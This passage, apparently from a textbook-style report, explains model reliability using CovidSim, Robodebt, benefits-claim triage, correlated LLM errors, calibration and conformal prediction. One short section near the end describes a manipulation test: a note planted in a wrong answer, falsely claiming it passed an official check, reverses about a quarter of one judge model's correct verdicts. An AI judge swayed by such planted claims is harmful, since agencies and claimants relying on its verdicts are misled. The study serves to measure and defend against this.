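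Critics soon reported that CovidSim failed a basic repeatability test. Researchers in Edinburgh had run it twice with the same settings, except that the second run reused a network file saved by the first. The results were "quite different", according to a press report copied into the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020). A review on the website Lockdown Sceptics claimed more broadly that identical seeds and parameters produced critically different results. Niklas Holsti, in a programmers' discussion group, reports more narrowly that the option for storing data changed how the program used its random-number generator, so the same seed led to a different sequence of numbers. He calls this an error in the program, but not evidence that it behaved unpredictably.

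The developers' reply that the simulation was stochastic only partly answered the criticism. Results are supposed to vary between seeds, but with a fixed seed, saving and reloading a file should change nothing. Programmers find bugs through discrepancies like this one. But a different sequence of random numbers can be just as good as the intended one, and the critics had not shown that the bug changed the average over many runs, which is what matters for a forecast.

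Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, then checked the code for Codecheck, a project he had co-founded to rerun the programs behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that his outputs were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the same code. Most differed from the figures in Report 9 by less than 5%. Since Report 9, the code had become deterministic for a fixed seed and the population data had changed slightly, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. Because all three changed together, the 5% does not measure random variation alone, but so small a difference makes it unlikely that the main findings were an accident of one run.

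Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge points out. Such a check can miss a wrong input, because even a perfect rerun would use the same value. For Report 9, the group assumed that 30% of hospitalized COVID-19 patients would need critical care with mechanical ventilation. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* calls this a significant overestimate. It came partly from early advice to put patients on ventilators quickly, and partly from confusion over the term "critical care", which in many countries includes less invasive treatment.

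Computational scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland later measured how much uncertain inputs mattered, in a study published in February 2021. CovidSim had 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial group, the researchers examined 60 and kept the 19 with the most influence. They gave each a plausible range. For example, the latent period, the time before an infected person becomes infectious, could be anything from 3 to 6 days. They then ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, with different combinations of values:

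| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each early case (R0) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start and end restrictions | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Ratio of output spread to input spread | 3.1 | 2.0 |

In the stricter scenario, the relative spread (standard deviation divided by the mean) of CovidSim's results was roughly three times that of its inputs. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for that scenario, and the newer code gave 9,500. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs gave totals five or six times the Report 9 figure. The difference that the code check found was trivial compared with this variation.

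The researchers also worked out which inputs caused the variation, using first-order Sobol indices:

S_i = V_i / V

V is the variance of the output, and V_i is the part that input i accounts for alone. An index of 0.3 means that learning the exact value of that input would remove 30% of the variance on average. The latent period, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated together accounted for roughly 50% of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67% in the looser one.

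*Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020) used a simpler method on another epidemic simulation, holding one group of inputs fixed at a time. For an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the transmission inputs reduced the uncertainty most, while fixing the initial cases and the contact network reduced it only in the early stage. Analysts can use either method to decide which facts to collect first, though the answer depends on the input ranges they chose.

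Even CovidSim's wide prediction ranges did not capture the UK's recorded deaths well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, so the 19 inputs could not have been the whole problem. The researchers rightly note that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match deaths in the following months. Its main conclusion was that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. That conclusion can hold even if the predicted totals are far off, but a minister deciding how many intensive-care beds to prepare needs accurate totals.

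Better software would have helped with only part of this. Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, argue that epidemic simulators should meet the safety standards that engineers apply to car and aircraft controls, but they set aside the epidemiological assumptions. Tests of that kind might well have caught the saved-file bug, but not the 30% assumption. *Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (2022) describes a fully documented rewrite of CovidSim. If two separately written programs agree, coding mistakes are less likely, but a rewrite copies the original design, including any structural errors. Agreement with a model with a different design would be better evidence about structure.

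### Whether anyone can verify a model of the world

*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well with a higher initial R0. The researchers who ran the uncertainty analysis concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Either change would produce more deaths in the first weeks, so a good match to the death count doesn't by itself show which is right.

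Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying something means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where everything relevant is known. Models of groundwater or climate describe open systems, and they rely on incomplete inputs and on measurements that themselves rest on assumptions.

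If such a model's prediction fails, modelers know that something is wrong but often can't tell which assumption caused the failure. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is correct, either. Someone who says "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home" may also stay home on a sunny day, so finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, several models can fit the same data, and two errors in one model can cancel out.

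The helpline has this problem too. A second model, with longer calls but some callers hanging up, could fit today's average wait of 40 minutes equally well. If the lower threshold brought 10% more calls, the original model would predict a 73-minute wait, while the second would predict a smaller increase because more callers would give up.

Oreskes and her co-authors are also skeptical of a common form of testing, in which modelers tune a model on half of the data and check it on the other half. Hydrologists call this tuning "calibration", a sense unrelated to stated probabilities. If the check fails and the modelers adjust the inputs again, the second half has become part of the tuning. A good fit to past data also may not last. Oreskes and her co-authors cite a review of five follow-up studies of hydrological models, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future.

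They conclude that observations can only partially confirm a model, and that models are most useful for asking "what if" questions and challenging existing beliefs. They suggest that the same limits apply to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

Engineers reply that this sets the wrong standard. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that people can verify code and its numerical solutions with high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle. The disagreement about verification is partly over terminology. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical parts of a model may be verifiable but object to applying the word to the model's claims about the world. Rykiel (1996) found equally mixed usage in ecology, where some authors considered validation essential, others thought it impossible, and others held that models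 can only be invalidated.

A second reply is that a model only has to be adequate for its purpose, even if it isn't true. Oreskes and colleagues had already considered this in discussing nuclear waste, where the purpose was to comply with federal regulations. They answered that the regulations might themselves be inadequate, and asked who decides what accuracy is acceptable. That is a serious objection to the choice of purpose, but not to having one. Their logical argument rules out certainty for every scientific theory, so it can't help an agency choose between two models, but testing the models against a stated purpose can. The agency could write down, before seeing any results, that the model must predict next month's wait to within 10 minutes, and then try the lower threshold on a small group of claims. Failing this test would be a good reason not to use the model, although passing would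 not prove it right.

### Language models as simulated actors

Researchers have recently begun using language models to play governments and other decision-makers in simulated crises. In an ordinary simulation, each actor follows written rules that a critic can read and change. A language model's choices depend on its training and its prompt, so a critic has no explicit rule to inspect. Its choices may also vary between runs, for the same reasons as other language-model outputs.

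Such a study may have few repeats. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played a nuclear crisis game in which both sides chose their moves at the same time, with options from surrender to a nuclear launch. Each pair of rivals played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. The researchers varied the scenarios to see whether the models adapted their strategies. That was a sensible use of 21 games, but it makes the effect of a scenario hard to separate from luck. Even if one model won all six games against a rival, its true chance of winning could be as low as about 61% by the usual 95% standard. A team might need almost 100 replays of one scenario to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often it ends in a nuclear launch. The replays would probably differ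 from one another, as the AI agents' repeated conclusions about investment data did.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared language models with human participants in several geopolitical simulations. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, was 0.41. Adding the human decisions lowered it to 0.39. Neither figure measures how much one model varies between runs. Several models had agreement scores above 0.5 with the human participants in the first round, but in the second round the scores fell to between about 0.16 and 0.33. Validating the models on the first round alone would therefore have overstated their agreement with people in the second. Agreement was highest for a wildfire and lowest for a dispute in the Arctic.

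The researchers suggest that the models resemble each other partly because of shared training. If so, getting the same result from a second language model is weak confirmation, like agreement between two epidemic simulations with the same design.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models bargained over Greenland's sovereignty, choosing from eight actions. The researchers compared the models' behavior with records of past crises and with foreign-policy benchmarks, but no people played the same game, and the simulation did not run at full scale. They caution that a model playing a country reproduces patterns in its training data about how that country is expected to behave, "not real political psychology". They propose giving the same roles and actions to policy students or experts. Such a test would need several groups, because one game played by people, like one run of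 the simulation, would show only one possible outcome.

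## Answers that are repeatable but wrong

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly repeatable. Someone who weighs 70 kilos sees 72 every time, and the average of a hundred readings is still 72. Measurement specialists would call this scale reliable but not valid. To them, reliability means that repeated measurements agree, and validity means that the output measures what someone needs to know to make the decision. Engineers often use "reliability" more broadly, for a system that keeps doing its job.

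A standard formula separates the two kinds of error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. The faulty scale has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its average squared error is 4. A second scale that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilo, has an average squared error of 1. It is the better scale even for a single weighing, although its readings vary.

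When decisions are yes-or-no, poor repeatability limits how accurate a system can be. If a system flags a claim in one run and passes it in the next, one of the two answers must be wrong. In the agency's repeat test, the answers for 30 of 1,000 claims changed. The two runs therefore contain at least 30 errors between them, an average of 15 per run, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 98.5%. Good repeatability doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a system whose answers never change could still be wrong about every claim.

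### Base rates

Suppose the benefits system is now perfectly repeatable, and investigators check all 1,000 of the month's claims to see how good its flags are. They find the 20 wrong claims and get these counts:

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| No flag | 4 | 946 | 950 |

The system is right about 962 of the 1,000 claims, so it is 96.2% accurate. It catches 16 of the 20 wrong claims, or 80%, but only 16 of its 50 flags, or 32%, are correct. The broken system that gives every claim a 10, and so flags none, is more accurate, at 98%.

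The flags are mostly wrong because wrong claims are rare. Their share of all claims, called the base rate, is 2%. The system mistakenly flags only about 3.5% of correct claims, but there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so these mistakes outnumber the wrong claims it catches. With b for the base rate, s for the share of wrong claims that the system catches, and f for the share of correct claims that it flags:

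share of flags that are right = b s / (b s + (1 − b) f)

A much larger share of the same system's flags would be right if wrong claims were more common. At a base rate of 20%, 85% would be right, but at 0.2%, only about 4% would be. If the developer had tested it on a collection in which half the claims were wrong, the figure would have been 96%, and the agency might have bought the system expecting almost every flag to be right.

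A flag is still informative, because 16 of the system's 50 flagged claims are wrong, compared with an average of one in 50 claims picked at random. A caseworker therefore has good reason to look at a flagged file. But the flag is a poor reason to stop someone's income, since the part-time worker with the score of 83 is more likely than not to be one of the 34 people who did nothing wrong.

The agency can't decide from accuracy whether to use the system at all. Compared with flagging nobody, the system catches 16 wrong claims but adds 34 needless flags. Using it is worthwhile only if catching one wrong claim matters more than sparing about two people a needless flag. The agency may well think so if a flag leads to a phone call, but the answer is less obvious if a flag delays someone's rent money for six weeks.

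### Stable answers that fail a check

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested whether language models that repeat their answers also get them right. Riasat asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to pick genes from a table, running each prompt ten times at temperature zero. For each gene, the table gave the size of the difference in activity between lung tumor and lymph node samples, and an adjusted p-value, which is smaller when the evidence for a difference is stronger.

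Riasat compared lists of genes using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Repeated runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly throughout, but agreement with the reference lists, which came straight from the statistical results, varied a great deal:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
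|---|---|---|---|
| List genes with an adjusted p-value up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Choose the best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No gene in the table met the condition in the first task, so the right answer was an empty list. Claude scored 0, which means it listed genes anyway. In the second task, 35 genes qualified. Gemini included all of them, but its low score implies that it listed about 125 genes, apparently almost the whole borderline group. A program of a few lines could do either task without error.

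The third task is weaker evidence because its reference may not be valid. The models were told to consider both the p-value and the size of the difference, but the reference ranked genes by p-value alone. GPT-5.2 chose the same 20 genes in all ten runs, and only five were on the reference list. It may have chosen badly, or it may have followed the instruction more closely than the reference did.

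In a further test, Claude returned about 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A fault in how the table reached the model might explain such a complete failure. Comparing repeated runs would not have revealed the error, because the invented names recurred, but looking up each name in the table would have. The study used only one dataset, and some of the stability is unsurprising because the model ran at temperature zero.

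*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar gap with sampling turned on. Students in a graduate course had models answer difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark, 50 times per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of the 50 runs on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, gave steady answers less often, and 36% of them were wrong. Steadier answers were still somewhat more likely to be right for every model and prompt tested, so repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The models are more than a year old, so the percentages could be quite different for current ones, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

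### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Riasat could check the models against the table they had received. But often nobody has a record of what the decision depends on, so developers train the model to predict a proxy, something they do have records of. The model can then be repeatable and accurate on its test set and still lead to a wrong decision.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems spent less on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from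 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One lives near a clinic and receives care costing $10,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work to see a doctor and receives care costing $6,000. A model that predicted both costs to the dollar would rank the first patient higher, and the program would choose her if it had one place left. The test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because its "correct answers" are also costs. To find it, someone has to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

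A score's validity depends on its use. A score that predicts cost can be valid for forecasting a hospital's budget but invalid for choosing patients. Epic's first sepsis model had a related problem, because it dated the onset of sepsis from a clinician's response to it.

The benefits agency could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong among both employees and self-employed people, but investigators have checked half of the self-employed claims and only a tenth of the employees' claims. If the agency records every unchecked claim as correct, its files will show errors in 1% of self-employed claims and 0.2% of employees' claims. A model trained on these files would rate self-employed people as five times as risky. It would be predicting where investigators had looked, and they would return to the same group with each new round of flags.

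### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to recover alleged overpayments of benefits, made repeatable errors on a national scale without any machine learning. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, it compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income on their tax returns, and issued a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment. To make the comparison, it spread the annual income evenly over the year.

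This invented case, with simplified rules, shows how averaging income can produce a false debt. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives the full $500. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $250 a fortnight. The calculation therefore gives her a debt of $250 × 13, or $3,250, although she owes nothing.

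This calculation gives $3,250 on every run, and a second program written by somebody else would give the same result. The tax figure is correct, and the averaged amounts add up to it exactly. The error is treating a yearly average as evidence of what she earned in particular fortnights, which determined her entitlement. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found nothing wrong. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

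The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and decided in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that followed.

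The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She meant "unreliable" in its everyday sense, since the method was highly reliable in the measurement sense. Her qualification about other evidence matters because an official who looked only at the averaged figures would have calculated the same debt, whereas a few payslips would have shown that the student had no work when she claimed.

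The arithmetic was only part of the failure. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, and Holmes wrote that the scheme had failed the public interest in many other ways. One worked example could have exposed the flaw before the first letter went out. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for almost three more years.

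### Whether agreement between models shows correctness

An agency that can't check every claim might ask several models and trust the answers they agree on. If three models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one question in 1,000, and the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right 90% of the time, the same as one model.

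*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

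The pattern appears in recent models as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI-written answers was better. On 400 pairs, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

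effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges would. Ten judgments from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, provide about as much as 3.5 independent ones. These figures don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only about 0.75% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about 5% of the time, so agreement would lower the risk of error by much less than the agency might assume.

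Voting works better on some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem once and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions from one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method picked the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. The four models never agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test.

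The mathematics answers could be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tended to differ. Liu suggests that wrong answers coincide more often in MMLU-Pro because it has ten options per question, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA has only four options and its wrong answers coincide less often. The number of options matters for the agency because, when the only answers are "pay" and "investigate", two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree.

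*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and an agency may not know in advance which model is best for its cases, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong.

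They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers. But this is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Models can share an error because they learned from the same kinds of text. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* gives an example from Scrum, a method of organizing software teams. All three models gave the same wrong answer, that one team member, the Product Owner, is the main person responsible for engaging with stakeholders. The official guide gives that job to the whole team, but the researchers point out that years of blogs and training courses assign it to the Product Owner. If the agency's rules on childcare changed last year, several models could all give the old rule.

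Some shared errors come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models answered incorrectly, and traced some of the agreement on a single wrong answer to flawed questions. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on a document the models hadn't received. Published rates of shared error are therefore probably somewhat too high.

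Shared errors can also affect people who apply to several organizations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Part of this gap is legitimate because some applicants were a poor match for the job. Still, the result suggests that using different models only partly addresses Creel and Hellman's worry that one algorithm could shut a person out everywhere.

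Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini models when they forecast events. Some of that correlation arises because forecasters who face the same surprising event will all miss in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared error patterns over 62 tasks and found a much lower correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among eight other models.

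The agency would have to measure the overlap on its own claims, using cases that investigators have fully checked. Suppose a second model, like the first, missed 4 claims and needlessly flagged 34. By chance alone, both models would get about two of the same claims wrong. If the investigators find 25 shared errors, the second model is repeating about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes.

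## Confidence scores and which cases go to a person

The agency can't have caseworkers check all 1,000 claims every month, but it could have them check those with the most doubtful answers. Decision models and many classifiers return a probability with each answer. If the wrong answers mostly have low probabilities, caseworkers can concentrate on the low-probability answers and the agency can accept the rest. Some wrong answers will still have high probabilities, and the agency needs to know how many.

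### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens than to the others. A system can have either property without the other.

Suppose one model gives each of the 1,000 claims a 2% chance of being wrong. Since 20 are wrong, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker who used it to choose files would do no better than picking at random. A second model gives each of the 20 wrong claims a 60% chance of being wrong and each of the 980 correct ones a 50% chance. It discriminates perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet its probabilities imply that about 500 claims are wrong. The agency could use the second model to decide which files to check first, because that depends only on the ranking, but not to estimate how many errors remain in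 the unchecked files.

The same distinction applies to confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own chosen answer. Here the event is that the answer is right. To measure calibration, testers usually sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 80 are correct, the gap is 0.10. If it also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are correct, that gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

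ECE = (100/400) × 0.10 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.025

Even with an ECE as low as 0.025, the overconfident answers are the ones the agency would be most likely to accept unchecked. An ECE of zero can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. If 90 of the 100 answers at 90% confidence were correct, the gap would disappear, even if the system was right about 49 of 50 employees and only 41 of 50 self-employed people.

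The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For the 100 answers at 90% confidence with 80 correct:

Brier score = (80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.17

Lowering the stated confidence to 80% would remove the calibration gap but would only reduce the score to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

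ECE and the Brier score can therefore rank models differently. Subramanian found that Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse ECE than Jev (0.087 against 0.019) but a better Brier score (0.061 against 0.119), probably because Opus was right more often. The comparison is rough, since Opus judged far fewer items.

Developers can try to repair poor calibration with temperature scaling, which applies the temperature formula for language models to the finished probabilities. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of cases with known answers. With two options, this leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for Jev on each of three tasks and got values from 0.65 to 4.45. On new cases, the correction improved the probabilities for one task and made them worse for the other two.

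### Accepting some answers and reviewing the rest

In selective prediction, a system's answer stands only if its confidence reaches a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the agency runs the system on a random sample of old claims whose correct answers it knows, and records each answer's confidence and whether it was right. On new claims, it accepts answers at or above the cutoff and sends the other claims to a caseworker. It then checks a sample of the new claims to estimate the error rate among accepted answers, and reports this with the share of answers it accepted. Either figure is misleading alone. For example, a system could reach a very low error rate by accepting very few answers.

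The final check needs new claims because the cutoff that looks best on one set of cases owes part of its success to luck.

Suppose a decision model checks whether the earnings declared in each of 1,000 claims match the employer's report, and 80 of its answers are wrong. A caseworker needs half an hour to review a file, and the agency has 100 staff hours a month, enough for 200 files.

| Cutoff | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Files to review | Hours needed |
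|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 920 | 40 | 4.3% | 80 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 200 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 400 | 200 |

A cutoff of 0.90 uses all the available hours. The 200 files sent for review contain 64 of the 80 wrong answers, compared with about 16 in a random selection of 200. But even if the caseworkers corrected every mistake they saw, the other 16 wrong answers would go through.

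The workload also varies from month to month. By chance alone, the number of files below the cutoff would usually fall between about 175 and 225, or 88 to 113 hours of work. The agency should decide in advance whether to let extra files wait or to lower the cutoff and let more errors through.

If the agency can put a price on errors, it can calculate the cutoff directly. A review is worth its cost when:

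(1 − confidence) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review

For example, if a review costs $20 and a wrong answer does $400 of harm, the agency should review every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which means a confidence cutoff of 0.95. That would take 200 staff hours, but the agency has only 100, so it stops at 0.90. It is then treating a wrong answer as if it did only $200 of harm. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch the errors and that the confidence is well calibrated. Choosing the 200 least certain files requires only good discrimination.

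A cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another. Freyer and colleagues found that between 1.71% and 12.77% of answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong, depending on the decision model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the sets will contain the right answer. The agency could accept the answer when the set contains only one, and send the claim to a caseworker when it contains more.

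To get sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, the agency might take 99 old claims with known answers. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of old claims and α is the share of misses the agency will tolerate. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.80, the set for a new claim includes every answer with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

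For the part-time worker's file, the model gave probabilities of 0.22 for "agree", 0.71 for "disagree" and 0.07 for "cannot tell". Her set contains "agree" and "disagree", so her claim goes to a caseworker. If "disagree" had a probability of 0.95, it would be the only answer in the set.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new claim comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets, which means more work for the caseworkers.

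The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new claims is equally likely. A change in the childcare rules or a wave of self-employed claimants would break this assumption. So would using only old claims that investigators had chosen to check, because those aren't a random sample of all claims.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over many claims and many possible sets of old claims. With one set of 99 old claims, the true figure would typically be between about 83% and 95%. The figure can also differ widely between groups. If the sets contain the right answer for 93% of 900 employees and 63% of 100 self-employed people, the overall figure is still 90%. The agency could extend the guarantee to each group by calculating a separate limit from that group's old claims. The guarantee would still not apply to each person, so nobody could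 tell the part-time worker that her own set has a 90% chance of being right.

The guarantee doesn't cover the accepted answers as a group, either. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims get a single answer and the other 400 get larger sets that always contain the right one. If 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right answer, all 100 are among the 600 accepted claims, an error rate of 17%. An agency that uses conformal prediction to route claims should still measure the errors among the answers it accepts.

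### Tests of routing by confidence

Subramanian compared the 14 decision models with four language-model judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. On JudgeBench, which asks which of two answers is correct, the decision models' accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%, while Opus reached 94.7%. Four decision models had an ECE between 0.019 and 0.031, lower than any of the language models, which ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. The worst-calibrated decision model had an ECE of 0.132.

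The models also differed in how much the order of the two answers mattered. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed between 7.7% and 38.6% of verdicts, depending on the decision model. Among the language models, it changed 29.3% of verdicts for Haiku, 9.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and less than 3% for the two that reasoned. Kev-4B was the decision model most affected by order, and averaging its probabilities from both orders raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points compared with a single order.

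Good calibration on ordinary text did not protect a model from manipulation. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer claiming that the answer had passed a check against the official solution. The note reversed none of the decision model DReX-Max's correct verdicts, but it reversed 23% of Jev's, although Jev was the best-calibrated judge in the comparison. If claimants can write such notes in a form, the agency can't rely on the confidence score to send their files to a person.

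Subramanian then tested routing, in which Jev or Perplexity's pplx-decider judged every item and Opus took over those with low confidence. Subramanian set the cutoff using 30% of the items and measured the results on the other 70%. Besides JudgeBench, the test sets were LLMBar, where the judge picks which of two answers follows the instructions better, and RewardBench 2, where it picks the best of four answers.

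| First model | Test set | First model alone | Share sent to Opus | Combined accuracy | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | LLMBar | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| pplx-decider | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider | RewardBench 2 | 81.1% | 6% | 84.7% | 90.5% |
| Jev | LLMBar | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Jev | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
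| Jev | RewardBench 2 | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |

pplx-decider matched Opus on LLMBar when it passed 17% of the items to Opus, but on its own it was only 1.7 percentage points behind, or about five items. On JudgeBench, the combination scored 2.9 points below Opus alone, even though Opus judged 41% of the items. The cutoff failed on RewardBench 2 because Subramanian had only 78 questions for choosing it, and they happened to be easier than the rest. As a result, Jev passed nothing to Opus and stayed 8.5 points behind. Subramanian concludes that choosing a cutoff takes a few hundred cases with known answers from the actual workload.

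Li and colleagues needed fewer labeled cases. They used Jev as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second, and wanted the combination to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. In simulations, choosing the lowest cutoff that met this limit on the labeled cases broke the limit on new cases 40% to 50% of the time, however many labeled cases they used. A stricter rule required even a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within two points. With roughly 100 labeled cases, this rule broke the limit about 5% of the time.

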